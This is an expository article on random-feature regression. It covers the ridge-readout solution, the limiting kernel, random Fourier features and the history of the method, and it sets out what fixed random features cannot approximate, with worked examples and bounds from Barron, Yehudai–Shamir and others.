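# Random-feature regression: what a trained linear readout can and cannot learn from a fixed random feature map

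## What is random-feature regression?

Random-feature regression is a supervised learning method with two stages. It first passes each input through many nonlinear functions whose parameters are drawn at random and never adjusted. It then fits a linear function of their outputs by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Rahimi and Recht gave the method its present form in 2007, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, to speed up kernel methods, which predict from similarities between data points. Theorists now study it mostly as a simplified neural network. It has hidden units and a nonlinearity, but training doesn't change the hidden units, so its error often has an exact formula.

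### The model and its solution

Take an input x with d coordinates. Draw N weight vectors w_1, …, w_N independently from some distribution, usually a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere, and choose a nonlinear function σ of one variable. A common choice is the ReLU, σ(t) = max(0, t). The prediction is

f(x) = a_1 σ(⟨w_1, x⟩) + … + a_N σ(⟨w_N, x⟩),

where ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product. Each number σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) is a feature of x, and the function φ that sends x to the whole list of N features is the random feature map. The coefficients a_1, …, a_N form the linear readout. They are all that training sets. In the language of neural networks this is a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) uses a deeper version, in which φ(x) is the last hidden layer of a random network with several layers, and the readout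 on top works in the same way.

The training data are n pairs (x_j, y_j), where each label y_j is the value of an unknown target function f⋆ at x_j, plus noise. Evaluating every feature on every training input gives an n × N matrix Φ, whose row j holds the features of x_j. Ridge regression then picks the readout a that minimises

‖y − Φa‖² + λ‖a‖²,

with a penalty λ ≥ 0. Setting the gradient to zero gives a closed form, which has two equivalent versions:

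â = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The two formulas agree because Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI) = (ΦᵀΦ + λI)Φᵀ. The formula with ΦᵀΦ inverts an N × N matrix and the formula with ΦΦᵀ inverts an n × n matrix, so one uses the formula with the smaller matrix.

Papers scale λ differently, so their values need converting before they can be compared. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) divides every feature by √N, so its λ corresponds to Nλ in the objective above. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) averages the squared errors over the n samples and multiplies the penalty by N/d, so its λ corresponds to nNλ/d.

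Training is easy because f is linear in a, however nonlinear it is in x. The objective is quadratic in a, and its matrix of second derivatives is 2(ΦᵀΦ + λI) everywhere. For λ > 0 this matrix is positive definite, so the objective has exactly one minimum and no other stationary points. If we also train the w_i, the objective is no longer convex. Swapping two different hidden units in a best-fitting network gives another minimum, because the network still computes the same function. The point halfway between these minima has two identical hidden units and will usually fit worse, which a convex function does not allow. With the first layer frozen, gradient descent reaches the same solution as the formula, but more slowly. As Mei and Montanari note, gradient flow (gradient descent with very small steps) from a = 0 converges to the λ → 0 limit of the ridge solution, and stopping it early acts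 much like a positive λ. *To Grok Grokking* (2026), a study of the delay that sometimes separates fitting the training data from predicting well, treats the random-feature network as a special case of linear regression, and the network's loss curves there look like those of ordinary ridge regression.

The quantity of interest is the test error, the average squared gap between target and prediction on a fresh input:

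R = E_x[(f⋆(x) − f(x; â))²].

R still depends on the training set and the draw of the weights. In the setting Mei and Montanari analyse, R concentrates around its average as N, n and d grow together, so a formula for the average also approximates R in a single large run.

### A worked example on four corners

Suppose the input has two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the target is their product, x1·x2. The target is 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

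No linear function fits these labels, even with a constant term. For f = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2, the sums f(1, 1) + f(−1, −1) and f(1, −1) + f(−1, 1) both equal 2·b0, but the labels require the first to be 2 and the second to be −2.

Four ReLU features are enough if their weight vectors point at the four corners:

| Corner | Label | w = (1, 1) | w = (−1, −1) | w = (1, −1) | w = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
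| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each corner activates a different single feature, so the readout (½, ½, −½, −½) reproduces every label. At λ = 0, the fitted function is ½(|x1 + x2| − |x1 − x2|), which equals the product x1x2 at the corners but not in general. At (2, 2) it gives 2 instead of 4. Because Φ is twice the identity matrix, a positive λ shrinks the ridge predictions to 4/(4 + λ) times the labels, or ±0.8 at λ = 1.

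I chose those weight vectors by looking at the problem, but a random draw can fail. If all four vectors have a positive inner product with (1, 1), they all have a negative inner product with (−1, −1). The ReLU sets these negative values to zero, so f(−1, −1) = 0 for any readout. The label there is 1, and neither more data nor a different λ can correct the error.

If the distribution of w favours no direction, each weight vector has an even chance of a positive inner product with (1, 1), so the chance that none of the four does is 1/16. The same can happen at any corner, and allowing for overlaps, four random features leave at least one corner dead, with every feature zero there, with probability 60/256, or about 23%. In another 16 cases out of 256, every corner has a nonzero feature, but two neighbouring corners share the only one they have. That feature is positive at both corners, while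 their labels have opposite signs, so no coefficient can fit both. Four random ReLU features therefore fit the four labels about 70% of the time. With ten features, the chance of a dead corner is 0.4%.

### The limiting kernel

The second version of the closed form gives the prediction at a new input x as

f(x; â) = φ(x)ᵀΦᵀ(ΦΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The features enter only through inner products between the feature lists of two inputs. Divide such an inner product by N and it becomes an average over the random weights:

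K_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩)σ(⟨w_i, x′⟩).

The terms are independent draws from the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers the average converges, as N grows, to its expectation

K(x, x′) = E_w[σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨w, x′⟩)].

This is the limiting kernel. It measures how far the same random units tend to be active on both inputs. For ReLU features with standard Gaussian weights, Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out the integral. Up to a factor of 2 in their definition, it is

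K(x, x′) = (1/2π) ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between x and x′. On the four corners this gives 1 for a corner with itself, 1/π ≈ 0.32 for neighbouring corners and 0 for opposite ones, since no ReLU unit can be active on both x and −x.

Putting K in place of K_N turns the random-feature prediction into kernel ridge regression:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K_n + (λ/N) I)⁻¹y.

Here K_n is the n × n matrix of similarities among the training inputs, and k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input. The prediction is a weighted sum of the entries of k(x), and its penalty is λ/N in the scaling used here. The prediction no longer depends on the random weights, and a finite calculation gives its value for infinitely many features. Misiakiewicz and Montanari stress that the law of large numbers does not determine how large N must be before the finite model behaves like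 the infinite one.

The kernel's eigenfunctions and eigenvalues determine which functions such a method learns easily. The kernel acts on a function g by replacing g(x) with the average of K(x, x′)g(x′) over random inputs x′. This changes the shape of most functions, but it only multiplies an eigenfunction by a constant, its eigenvalue. A target can be split into eigenfunctions, which are independent patterns, and each eigenvalue is the weight the kernel gives to that pattern.

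On the four corners, each equally likely, the eigenfunctions are the constant function, x1, x2 and x1·x2. At any corner, the kernel gives weight 1 to that corner, 0.32 to each of its two neighbours, where the product x1·x2 has the opposite sign, and 0 to the opposite corner. The weighted average of the product is therefore (1 − 0.64)/4 ≈ 0.09 times its value at that corner, so its eigenvalue is about 0.09. The same calculation gives about 0.41 for the constant and 0.25 for each of x1 and x2, so the product, which depends on both coordinates, has the smallest eigenvalue.

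Ridge regression shrinks patterns with small eigenvalues the most. If the training set contains each corner once (n = 4), kernel ridge regression with penalty 1 returns the fraction 4μ/(4μ + 1) of a target with eigenvalue μ. It keeps half of x1 but only 27% of x1·x2. The formula is more complicated for random samples, but the pattern is similar. Components with large eigenvalues can be learned from few samples, while those with small eigenvalues need many. These differences become much larger in high dimension. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and weights with no preferred direction, the eigenfunctions are polynomials grouped by degree. About d^k/k! of them have degree k and share one eigenvalue, which for a typical σ is of order d^(−k).

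### Random Fourier features

The other standard example starts from a kernel and derives the features from it. Rahimi and Recht considered kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). By Bochner's theorem, a continuous function of x − x′ is a valid kernel exactly when it is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure. If the kernel is scaled so that every point has similarity 1 with itself, this measure is a probability distribution p over frequency vectors ω.

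We draw D frequencies ω_i from p and use cos⟨ω_i, x⟩ and sin⟨ω_i, x⟩, each divided by √D, as the 2D features. Because cos A cos B + sin A sin B = cos(A − B), the inner product of the feature vectors for x and x′ is the average of cos⟨ω_i, x − x′⟩ over the drawn frequencies, and its expected value is the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel above, p is the standard Gaussian. For the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖₁), p is a product of Cauchy distributions. The features √2 cos(⟨ω, x⟩ + b), with b drawn uniformly from [0, 2π], have the same expected inner product. They have the form σ(⟨w, x⟩) with a cosine for σ and an added offset.

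Since each term lies between −1 and 1, the probability that the estimate for one fixed pair of inputs differs from the kernel by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). About 1,060 frequencies are enough to get within 0.1 with 99% probability. Rahimi and Recht proved that a number of order (d/ε²) log(1/ε) is enough for all pairs in a bounded region at once. The size of the region and the curvature of the kernel also appear inside the logarithm.

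### Where the idea came from

Random connections date back to the perceptron. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a hypothetical nervous system in which sensory units connect to a layer of association cells through wiring "assumed to be random", and the association cells drive the responses. Learning changed the strength of each association cell's output but not the random wiring.

The infinite-width limit came from Bayesian statistics. Neal (1994) put a prior on all the weights of a network and let the number of hidden units go to infinity. With Gaussian output weights, the network's random function becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Neal showed that the limit exists but did not derive its covariance function. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, calculated it for sigmoidal and Gaussian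 hidden units, and apart from constants for the output layer it is the limiting kernel defined above. The Gaussian-process prediction is the kernel ridge formula with the noise variance as the penalty. In a small test with a single input, Williams found that finite networks mostly needed hundreds of hidden units to match the infinite one, though occasionally ten were enough.

An exact kernel method has to store an n × n matrix, and in the plain version its computation grows as n³. In 2007, training a nonlinear support vector machine, the leading kernel classifier of the time, on half a million examples could take days. Rahimi and Recht reversed Neal's limit by replacing an infinite feature list with a finite random sample of it. On the Adult data set, a classification task with 32,000 examples, 500 random frequencies and a least-squares fit gave 14.9% error in 9 seconds, against 15.1% in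 7 minutes for an exact support vector machine. On the Forest Cover data, with 522,000 examples, however, 5,000 frequencies gave 11.6% error, while the exact machine reached 2.2%. A different random map, which sorts inputs into the cells of randomly shifted grids, also reached 2.2%, taking 25 minutes against the exact machine's 44 hours. The choice of random features evidently mattered, and Rahimi and Recht suggested that the grid did better because it preserves which points are close together, which helps on tasks that require something nearer to memorisation.

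*Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) lists several independent reinventions of random-feature regression, including functional-link networks and "extreme learning machines". It also applies the theory to the cerebellum and the insect mushroom body, which have layers whose wiring looks roughly random.

### Why theorists adopted it

Engineers liked random features for the speed-up. Theorists liked them mainly because they help isolate the effect of learning features. A random-feature model is nonlinear in its inputs and can have far more parameters than samples, but its features are fixed before any labels are used. If a fully trained network does better on the same task, the improvement must come from changing its features or from the different way it was fitted. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) makes this kind of comparison between a random-feature student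 network and student networks that train their hidden weights.

Random-feature regression is also the simplest of a family of models that come from linearising neural networks. Expanding a two-layer network to first order in its weights around their random starting values splits the change in its output into two parts. One comes from changing the readout weights and is exactly the random-feature model. The other comes from small changes to the first-layer weights. Under some initialisations, the weights of a very wide network barely change during training (called lazy training), so the expansion describes the trained network well. Misiakiewicz and Montanari treat random features as a toy version of this regime. The columns of Φ are independent draws, which makes the matrix much easier to analyse than its counterpart for the full expansion.

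Ordinary linear regression is simpler, but its number of parameters equals the input dimension d, so the two can't vary independently. With random features, the number of features N can vary while d stays fixed. Mei and Montanari relied partly on this to derive their exact formula for double descent, the pattern in which test error peaks when N is near the number of training examples n, then falls again as N grows.

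### Too few features, too little data

Two separate shortages can make a random-feature model wrong, and the four corners show both.

Suppose first that the draw has left the corner (−1, −1) dead. The prediction there will be 0 however many labeled examples of each corner we have, so the error averaged over the four corners is at least ¼. The approximation error is the error that remains with unlimited data, which is the smallest value of E_x[(f⋆(x) − f(x; a))²] over all readouts a. It depends on the target and on the features drawn, and only more or better features reduce it.

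With infinitely many features, the model is kernel ridge regression. If it is trained with a vanishing penalty on three corners, leaving out (−1, −1), it fits all three labels exactly but predicts about −1.05 at the missing corner, where the true value is 1. Of the functions that fit the training labels, the method picks the one with the smallest norm under its kernel, and this kernel penalizes x1·x2 more than any other pattern. The error remains however many features are added, but goes away once the fourth label is included.

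For classification, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, the 2008 sequel to the Fourier-features paper, bounds the excess error of a network with randomly drawn features by a constant times 1/√n + 1/√N, where n is the number of training examples and N is the number of features. The bound assumes bounded features and measures error relative to the best function in a restricted class, the weighted combinations of features in which no feature's weight exceeds C times the probability density of drawing it. The constant grows in proportion to C. If a target depends heavily on features that the sampling rarely produces, C is large and the bound is too loose to be informative at any realistic N.

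A sharper statement is available in high dimension. Misiakiewicz and Montanari take inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d, weights uniform on the unit sphere, a small enough ridge penalty, and an activation function with no missing polynomial components. Provided N and n differ by at least some power of d, and neither is close to a whole-number power of d, then as d grows

R(n, N) ≈ max{R(n, ∞), R(∞, N)}.

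The larger of the two errors makes up nearly all of the total. Adding samples therefore barely reduces the total when the number of features N is far below the number of samples n, and adding features barely reduces it when N is far above n. The formula does not cover N close to n, where Φ is nearly square and badly conditioned and the two errors are harder to separate.

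## Which functions can the readout reach?

Every prediction is a weighted sum of the N features ψ_i(x) = σ(⟨w_i, x⟩). The set of all such sums, called the span of the features, is an N-dimensional subspace of the space of functions. Whatever the data or the penalty, training can only choose a function from this subspace. The dead corner in the worked example is one case of this general limit.

We measure the distance between two functions by their average squared difference over the inputs. The best readout gives the function in the span nearest to the target f⋆, and the approximation error is the distance between the two. Let G be the N × N matrix with entries E_x[ψ_i ψ_j], and let b be the vector with entries E_x[ψ_i f⋆]. If the features are linearly independent, the nearest function has coefficients G⁻¹b, and the approximation error is E_x[f⋆²] − bᵀG⁻¹b.

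### A linear target

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, work out the case with no nonlinearity at all. The inputs are standard Gaussian, σ(t) = t, and the target is ⟨w⋆, x⟩ for some unit vector w⋆. A weighted sum of the features is ⟨a_1w_1 + … + a_Nw_N, x⟩, so its average squared error is just the squared distance

‖a_1w_1 + … + a_Nw_N − w⋆‖².

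The readout can produce exactly the vectors in the span of the w_i. If the distribution of the w_i is rotationally symmetric, this span is a random N-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. By symmetry, we can instead fix the subspace as the span of the first N coordinate axes and let w⋆ be a random unit vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal means, so the first N sum to N/d on average. The approximation error is the sum of the rest, which is 1 − N/d on average.

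With d = 100 and N = 50, half of the squared norm stays unexplained on average, however much data there is. The captured share has a standard deviation of about 0.07 across draws, and the error falls below ¼ in fewer than one draw in ten thousand. Yehudai and Shamir prove more generally that if N ≤ d/2, the error is at least ¼ for every choice of coefficients, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d.

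A method that learns the direction avoids this loss. Ordinary linear regression on x and a single hidden unit with trainable weights both reach zero error. The random-feature model needs N = 100 to do so, at which point the w_i span the whole space with probability one.

### Targets that are averages over the weights

There is also a positive result, and the 1/√N term in the Kitchen Sinks bound rests on it. It concerns the same restricted class of targets, those of the form

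f⋆(x) = E_w[g(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩)], with |g(w)| ≤ C for every w.

Such a target is an infinitely wide network whose weights follow the sampling distribution and whose readout is the function g. If we draw N weights and set a_i = g(w_i)/N, the prediction at any x is an average of N independent terms, each with mean f⋆(x). Its variance is at most C²E_w[σ(⟨w, x⟩)²]/N, so the typical error is of order C/√N. The best readout does at least as well, because these coefficients are one possible choice. For σ with bounded slope, Yehudai and Shamir strengthen this to a bound that holds at all x in the unit ball simultaneously, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

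The bound can be very loose. In the linear example with weight covariance I/d, each weight vector has length close to 1. The matching g is g(w) = d⟨w⋆, w⟩, which is unbounded for Gaussian weights but has finite variance. The sampled coefficients have expected squared error (d + 1)/N. For d = N = 100 this is 1.01, slightly worse than predicting zero everywhere, though the best readout on the same features has no error.

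C can also be enormous. For polynomials of degree k with coefficients no larger than 1, Yehudai and Shamir construct a suitable g whose size they bound by (12d)^(2k²), times a factor that depends on σ. For a quadratic in ten variables that is about 4 × 10¹⁶, and C/√N falls to 0.1 only when N reaches about 10³⁵. This is an upper bound on C, and a generous one. For a linear target in 100 dimensions, (12d)² is 1.44 million, while an explicit g for the same uniform weights never exceeds 300. (A later section covers how many features a polynomial really needs.)

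The argument does not require g to be bounded. Rudi and Rosasco (2018), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, point out that the functions with bounded g belong to a larger set, those whose g has a finite mean square. This larger set is the limiting kernel's function space, and it still excludes some simple targets. Celentano, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Minimum complexity interpolation in random features models*, note that when inputs and weights are uniform on spheres, a single hidden unit σ(⟨w⋆, x⟩) with a non-polynomial σ has infinite norm in this space. Its g would have to be a spike at w⋆. The section on single neurons covers the consequences.

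### Universal approximation

A target outside the kernel's function space can still be the limit of functions inside it. Cybenko and, independently, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White showed in 1989 that sums of sigmoidal units with trained weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. This property, called universal approximation, carries over to random weights at fixed d if σ is continuous, each unit has a random offset, σ(⟨w_i, x⟩ + b_i), and the distribution of weights and offsets reaches every region of parameter space. As N grows, the random units eventually include an arbitrarily close copy of each unit in a trained network that approximates the target well, and a readout that uses only those copies has almost the same error. This argument gives no useful estimate of N, because close copies are extremely rare in high dimension.

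The offsets matter. For ReLU features without them, max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, so any weighted sum f satisfies

f(x) − f(−x) = ⟨a_1w_1 + … + a_Nw_N, x⟩,

which is linear in x. Now let the target be x1·x2·x3 on the eight corners of a cube. It changes sign when x does, and it is uncorrelated with every linear function. The best readout predicts zero at every corner, whether N is ten or ten billion.

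Igelnik and Pao proved a convergence theorem for random hidden weights in the 1990s. As restated in *Approximation with Random Bases* (Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues, 2015), the expected error goes to zero as N grows, but the sampling distribution may change with N. Under further restrictions on the target and σ, the rate is again C/√N.

### One fixed set of features for many targets

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, compared trained and fixed features on the same class of targets. If the target is written as a combination of waves with frequencies ω, M is the sum of each wave's amplitude times ‖ω‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of ω's coordinates. M is large for functions that oscillate a lot. On the unit cube, Barron's theorem implies that some sum of N sigmoidal units, with all their weights chosen for the target, has root-mean-square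 error at most 2M/√N, where the exponent of N does not depend on the dimension d.

The proof uses the sampling argument again. Barron writes the target as an average over frequencies and draws N of them at random, from a distribution proportional to ‖ω‖₁ times the amplitude at ω. That distribution depends on the target, whereas the distribution in a random-feature model has to be chosen in advance.

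For fixed features the result is much worse. Whatever N functions one picks beforehand, random or not, some target in the class has error at least

κ(M/d)N^(−1/d),

where κ is a constant of at least about 1/214. The core of the proof resembles the linear example. Take 2N waves that are all uncorrelated with one another. An N-dimensional span captures on average N/(2N), or half, of each one's squared norm, so at least one wave keeps half of its squared norm outside the span. In high dimension there are a great many waves of low frequency, so 2N of them fit into the class with fairly large amplitudes.

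Halving an error that shrinks like 1/√N takes four times as many units, while halving one that shrinks like N^(−1/d) takes 2^d times as many. That factor is 1,024 for d = 10 and about 10³⁰ for d = 100.

The constant in the closed formula is so small, however, that it hides the gap at practical sizes. With d = 100 and two million features the formula gives 0.00004M, well below the 0.0014M that Barron guarantees for trained units. An earlier step of the same proof gives a better number. If the waves with ‖ω‖₁ ≤ 2πm include at least 2N different ones, the worst-case error is at least M/(4πm), and one can count the waves exactly. For d = 100:

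| N | Trained units: error at most | Any N fixed features: worst-case error at least |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.0071M | 0.027M |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0014M | 0.020M |
| 48,000,000 | 0.0003M | 0.016M |

Six hundred times as many fixed features lower the floor by only 40%.

Gorban and colleagues reconcile this floor with the C/√N bound for random features, which it seems to contradict. Barron's floor concerns the worst target in a whole class, while the sampling bound holds with high probability for a target with a given C. Suppose the features are waves drawn from a fixed distribution over the 2N frequencies in Barron's proof. At least one frequency has probability 1/(2N) or less. If the target is exactly the wave at that frequency, g must be at least 2N there, so C/√N is at least 2√N, which is too large to be a useful bound.

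Gorban and colleagues also compared two methods in a small experiment on a one-dimensional target made of three Gaussian bumps, two of them narrow. The first method added Gaussian units one at a time and kept a random candidate only if it passed a test against the target. Its squared error fell roughly as 1/N in all 100 trials. The second method drew its units at random without testing them and refitted all the coefficients by least squares. It did much worse up to N = 100, and its results varied widely between trials. Part of the gap may be because the second method drew its offsets from a range four times as wide, which puts many of its units outside the interval.

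Barron's comparison should be read with several limits in mind. The theorem for trained units guarantees that good weights exist, but Barron did not know of an algorithm that provably finds them in polynomial time. M can also grow exponentially with d, and a bounded M may be a stricter condition than it looks. M is finite if the target has square-integrable derivatives up to an order slightly above d/2, a condition that requires more smoothness as d grows. *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?* (2025) finds partial evidence that functions with bounded M have about (d − 1)/2 units of an unusual kind of smoothness, which would account for most of their good rate. Finally, a worst case over a class need not describe any particular problem. *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025) cites face recognition as a high-dimensional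 task on which linear combinations of a few features do well.

### Weights from a bounded range

Implementations often draw the weights uniformly from a fixed interval such as [−1, 1]. Sonoda, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the Approximation Lower Bound for Neural Nets with Random Weights*, claim that this leaves an error that remains however wide the network is. Their proof writes the target as an integral over all possible hidden units, much as a Fourier transform writes it as an integral over waves. It then drops the units whose weights fall outside the interval and treats the energy of the missing part as a lower bound on the error.

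The claim is too strong as stated, because hidden units overlap heavily. A target therefore has many representations, and units inside the range can make up for those outside it. For example, suppose the units are Gaussians exp(−(x − b)²) on a line, with b restricted to a short interval, and a square-integrable function h is uncorrelated with all of them. The correlation is an analytic function of b, so if it is zero on an interval, it is zero for every b, which is possible only if h = 0. Linear combinations of enough units from the short interval can therefore approximate any square-integrable function on the whole line.

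Sonoda and colleagues also measure the error over all of R^d, where for d ≥ 2 a single non-zero unit already has an infinite squared integral. Universal approximation concerns bounded regions, and there a bounded range of weights is enough for the usual activations. For ReLU units with offsets, this is because max(0, 10t) = 10·max(0, t), so a unit with large weights equals a unit with small weights and a larger coefficient. Sonoda and colleagues accept this for networks of finite width and add that the coefficients become large. For a smooth σ, subtracting two units whose weights differ by a small h in coordinate j and dividing by h gives approximately x_j·σ′(⟨w, x⟩ + b). Repeating this k times near w = 0 approximates any monomial of degree k, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a bounded region, but the coefficients are of order h^(−k).

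The experiments in the same paper fit this reading better than they fit the theorem. The target was a pair of Gaussian bumps on [0, 1], and the model had 10,000 sigmoid features and 500 training points. The mean relative training error over 50 runs was:

| Range of weights and offsets | Bump width 0.01 | Bump width 0.05 | Bump width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| [−10, 10] | 0.57 | 0.0064 | 0.00000006 |
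| [−100, 100] | 0.000002 | 0.00000008 | 0.00000007 |

With 10,000 random sigmoid features and 500 distinct inputs, the feature matrix has rank 500 with probability one. In exact arithmetic, some readout therefore fits all 500 labels whatever the range, so the large errors in the top row can't come from the span. They most likely arise because an exact fit needs coefficients too large for a least-squares solver in ordinary floating-point precision. The fit is still bad in practice, so the advice of Sonoda and colleagues to match the range to the target is sound.

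### The size of the coefficients

A function can therefore lie in the span of the random features, or arbitrarily close to it, and still be out of practical reach because the readout would need huge coefficients.

The linear example, again with d = 100 and weights with covariance I/d, shows this too. At N = 100 the span contains every linear function, so the approximation error is zero. The coefficients that reproduce the target satisfy ‖a‖² = 100/χ², where χ² is the square of a single standard Gaussian variable. The median of ‖a‖² is about 220, and one draw in ten gives more than 6,000, because some of the 100 random directions are nearly linear combinations of the others. At N = 200 the smallest exact solution has ‖a‖² ≈ 1, so the second hundred features reduce the median ‖a‖² by a factor of about 200, even though they add nothing to the span.

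Large coefficients amplify errors, since an independent error of size ε in every feature changes the prediction by about ε‖a‖. They also increase the ridge penalty. With n noiseless samples of this target, the ridge objective is about n for predicting zero and λ‖a‖² for the exact readout. At N = 100, the exact readout typically has the higher objective once λ exceeds n/220. At N = 200, this happens only when λ exceeds about n.

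Gorban and colleagues stress that if the coefficients must stay within fixed bounds, the number of random features needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. For example, suppose the w_i are random unit vectors in 100 dimensions and the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to at most 1. The combined vector's inner product with w⋆ then can't exceed the largest absolute inner product between w⋆ and any single w_i. Among a million random directions, that maximum is only about 0.47, so the squared error is at least (1 − 0.47)² ≈ 0.28. To get the squared error down to 0.01, at least one direction needs an inner product of 0.9, which takes about 10³⁷ draws. Without the limit on the coefficients, 100 directions are enough.

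The same trade-off is milder for trained networks. In Barron's result, the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most 2M. Under this bound, logistic units keep the 1/√N rate if the bound on their hidden weights grows roughly as √N·ln N. For random features, Yehudai and Shamir's main theorem on ReLU neurons gives a lower bound, exponential in d, on N times the largest coefficient, and they conjecture that N alone would have to be exponential in d.

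## How many features and samples does a polynomial target need?

N features span at most N dimensions, however large the coefficients, and the number of linearly independent polynomials of a given degree grows quickly with the input dimension d. Any fixed feature map therefore needs at least as many features as there are such polynomials to represent them all. For random features and unstructured inputs, about that many features are enough, and the number of samples n has the same lower limit.

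### The counting bound

Take M target functions φ_1, …, φ_M. (M is now a plain count, not Barron's measure of oscillation.) Suppose each has an average square of 1 and any two are orthogonal, which means that the average of φ_iφ_j over the inputs is zero. Fix any N features without looking at the targets, and choose functions u_1, …, u_N that span the same space and are themselves orthogonal with average square 1. The best readout for φ_j gives its projection onto this space, which captures the share

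⟨u_1, φ_j⟩² + … + ⟨u_N, φ_j⟩²

of its squared norm, where ⟨u, φ⟩ stands for E_x[uφ].

These shares sum to at most N over all M targets. For each u_i, the sum of ⟨u_i, φ_j⟩² over j is the squared norm of the projection of u_i onto the span of the targets, which is at most 1, and there are N functions u_i. The average share per target is therefore at most N/M.

Barron's floor for fixed features used this argument with 2N waves. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, gives a short proof that also covers randomly drawn features and targets that are only nearly orthogonal. If ε is the average error and S is the sum of ⟨φ_i, φ_j⟩² over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j, then

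N ≥ M(1 − ε)/(1 + √S).

For orthogonal targets S = 0, and this is the bound above.

Products of input bits make a clean example. Let the input have 30 coordinates, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be the product of k of them. Two different products are orthogonal, because multiplying them leaves a product of at least one bit, which averages to zero. With N = 1,000 features, the bound gives:

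| Bits in the product, k | Number of such targets, M | Average share missed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 0% |
| 3 | 4,060 | 75.4% |
| 4 | 27,405 | 96.4% |
| 5 | 142,506 | 99.3% |

These are averages over the targets. If the features were 1,000 of the three-bit products themselves, a readout would fit those perfectly and miss the other 3,060 entirely. When the features are random with independent, identically distributed weights, relabelling the coordinates does not change the distribution of the weights, so every three-bit product has the same expected share, at most 24.6%. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) uses a similar symmetry to get from the average bound to one explicit function that random features miss with high probability.

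The bound also limits what a model can do with n samples. The fitted readout has the form â = Φᵀc for some vector c of length n, so the prediction is a combination of the n functions φ(x)ᵀφ(x_1), …, φ(x)ᵀφ(x_n). It therefore lies in a space that doesn't depend on the labels and has dimension at most min(n, N). As *The merged-staircase property* (2022) points out, this minimum must be of order M. With 500 samples, a random-feature model captures on average at most 12.3% of a three-bit product, even with a million features.

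Hsu applies the same reasoning to every kernel method and notes that choosing the inputs well doesn't help if the learner chooses them before seeing any labels. Reaching an average error of 10% over the three-bit products requires at least 3,654 samples.

That is far more than the problem itself requires. A learner that checked all 4,060 products one by one would almost always find the right one from 20 random examples. A wrong product matches each label with probability ½, so on average only 0.004 wrong candidates survive all 20. The labels contain enough information, but a predictor restricted to a space that was fixed before the labels arrived can't use it. (The section on training the features covers what trained networks do on these targets.)

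### The degree limit on a sphere

The counting bound shows only what is impossible. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, found the exact limit for inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d and weights uniform on the unit sphere. Write P_ℓ f⋆ for the best approximation to the target by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. If N is larger than d^ℓ and smaller than d^(ℓ+1), in both cases by at least some small power of d, then with unlimited data

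R(∞, N) ≈ E_x[(f⋆(x) − P_ℓ f⋆(x))²],

with an error that becomes negligible relative to the size of f⋆ as d grows. The readout fits the degree-ℓ part of the target and nothing above it. If we plot the error against log N/log d, we get a staircase that drops near each whole number.

The result holds for any fixed target, whereas Barron's lower bound concerned the worst target in a class. The readout can't go beyond degree ℓ for practically any σ, but reaching degree ℓ requires σ to have a component of every degree up to ℓ. For a σ that doesn't change with d, this means E[σ(G)He_k(G)] ≠ 0 for k = 0, …, ℓ, where G is a standard Gaussian and He_k is the kth Hermite polynomial, which has degree k and is orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree under the Gaussian distribution. The plain ReLU fails this condition for ℓ ≥ 3, for the same reason that it missed x1·x2·x3 on the cube. A shifted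 ReLU such as max(0, t − 0.5) satisfies it.

Rotational symmetry links the theorem to the counting bound. Rotating the target has the same effect as rotating the weights the other way, which leaves their distribution unchanged, so the features capture the same expected share of a target and of each rotated copy. The rotated copies of a purely degree-k target are spread evenly over the B_k-dimensional space of such functions, so N features capture an expected share of at most N/B_k. For d = 100 and k = 3, B_k is 171,600, so a readout with 20,000 features captures on average less than 12% of any purely cubic target, however much data there is.

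The number of monomials up to a given degree indicates where the steps lie:

| Input dimension d | Degree at most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31 | 496 | 5,456 | 46,376 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4,598,126 |
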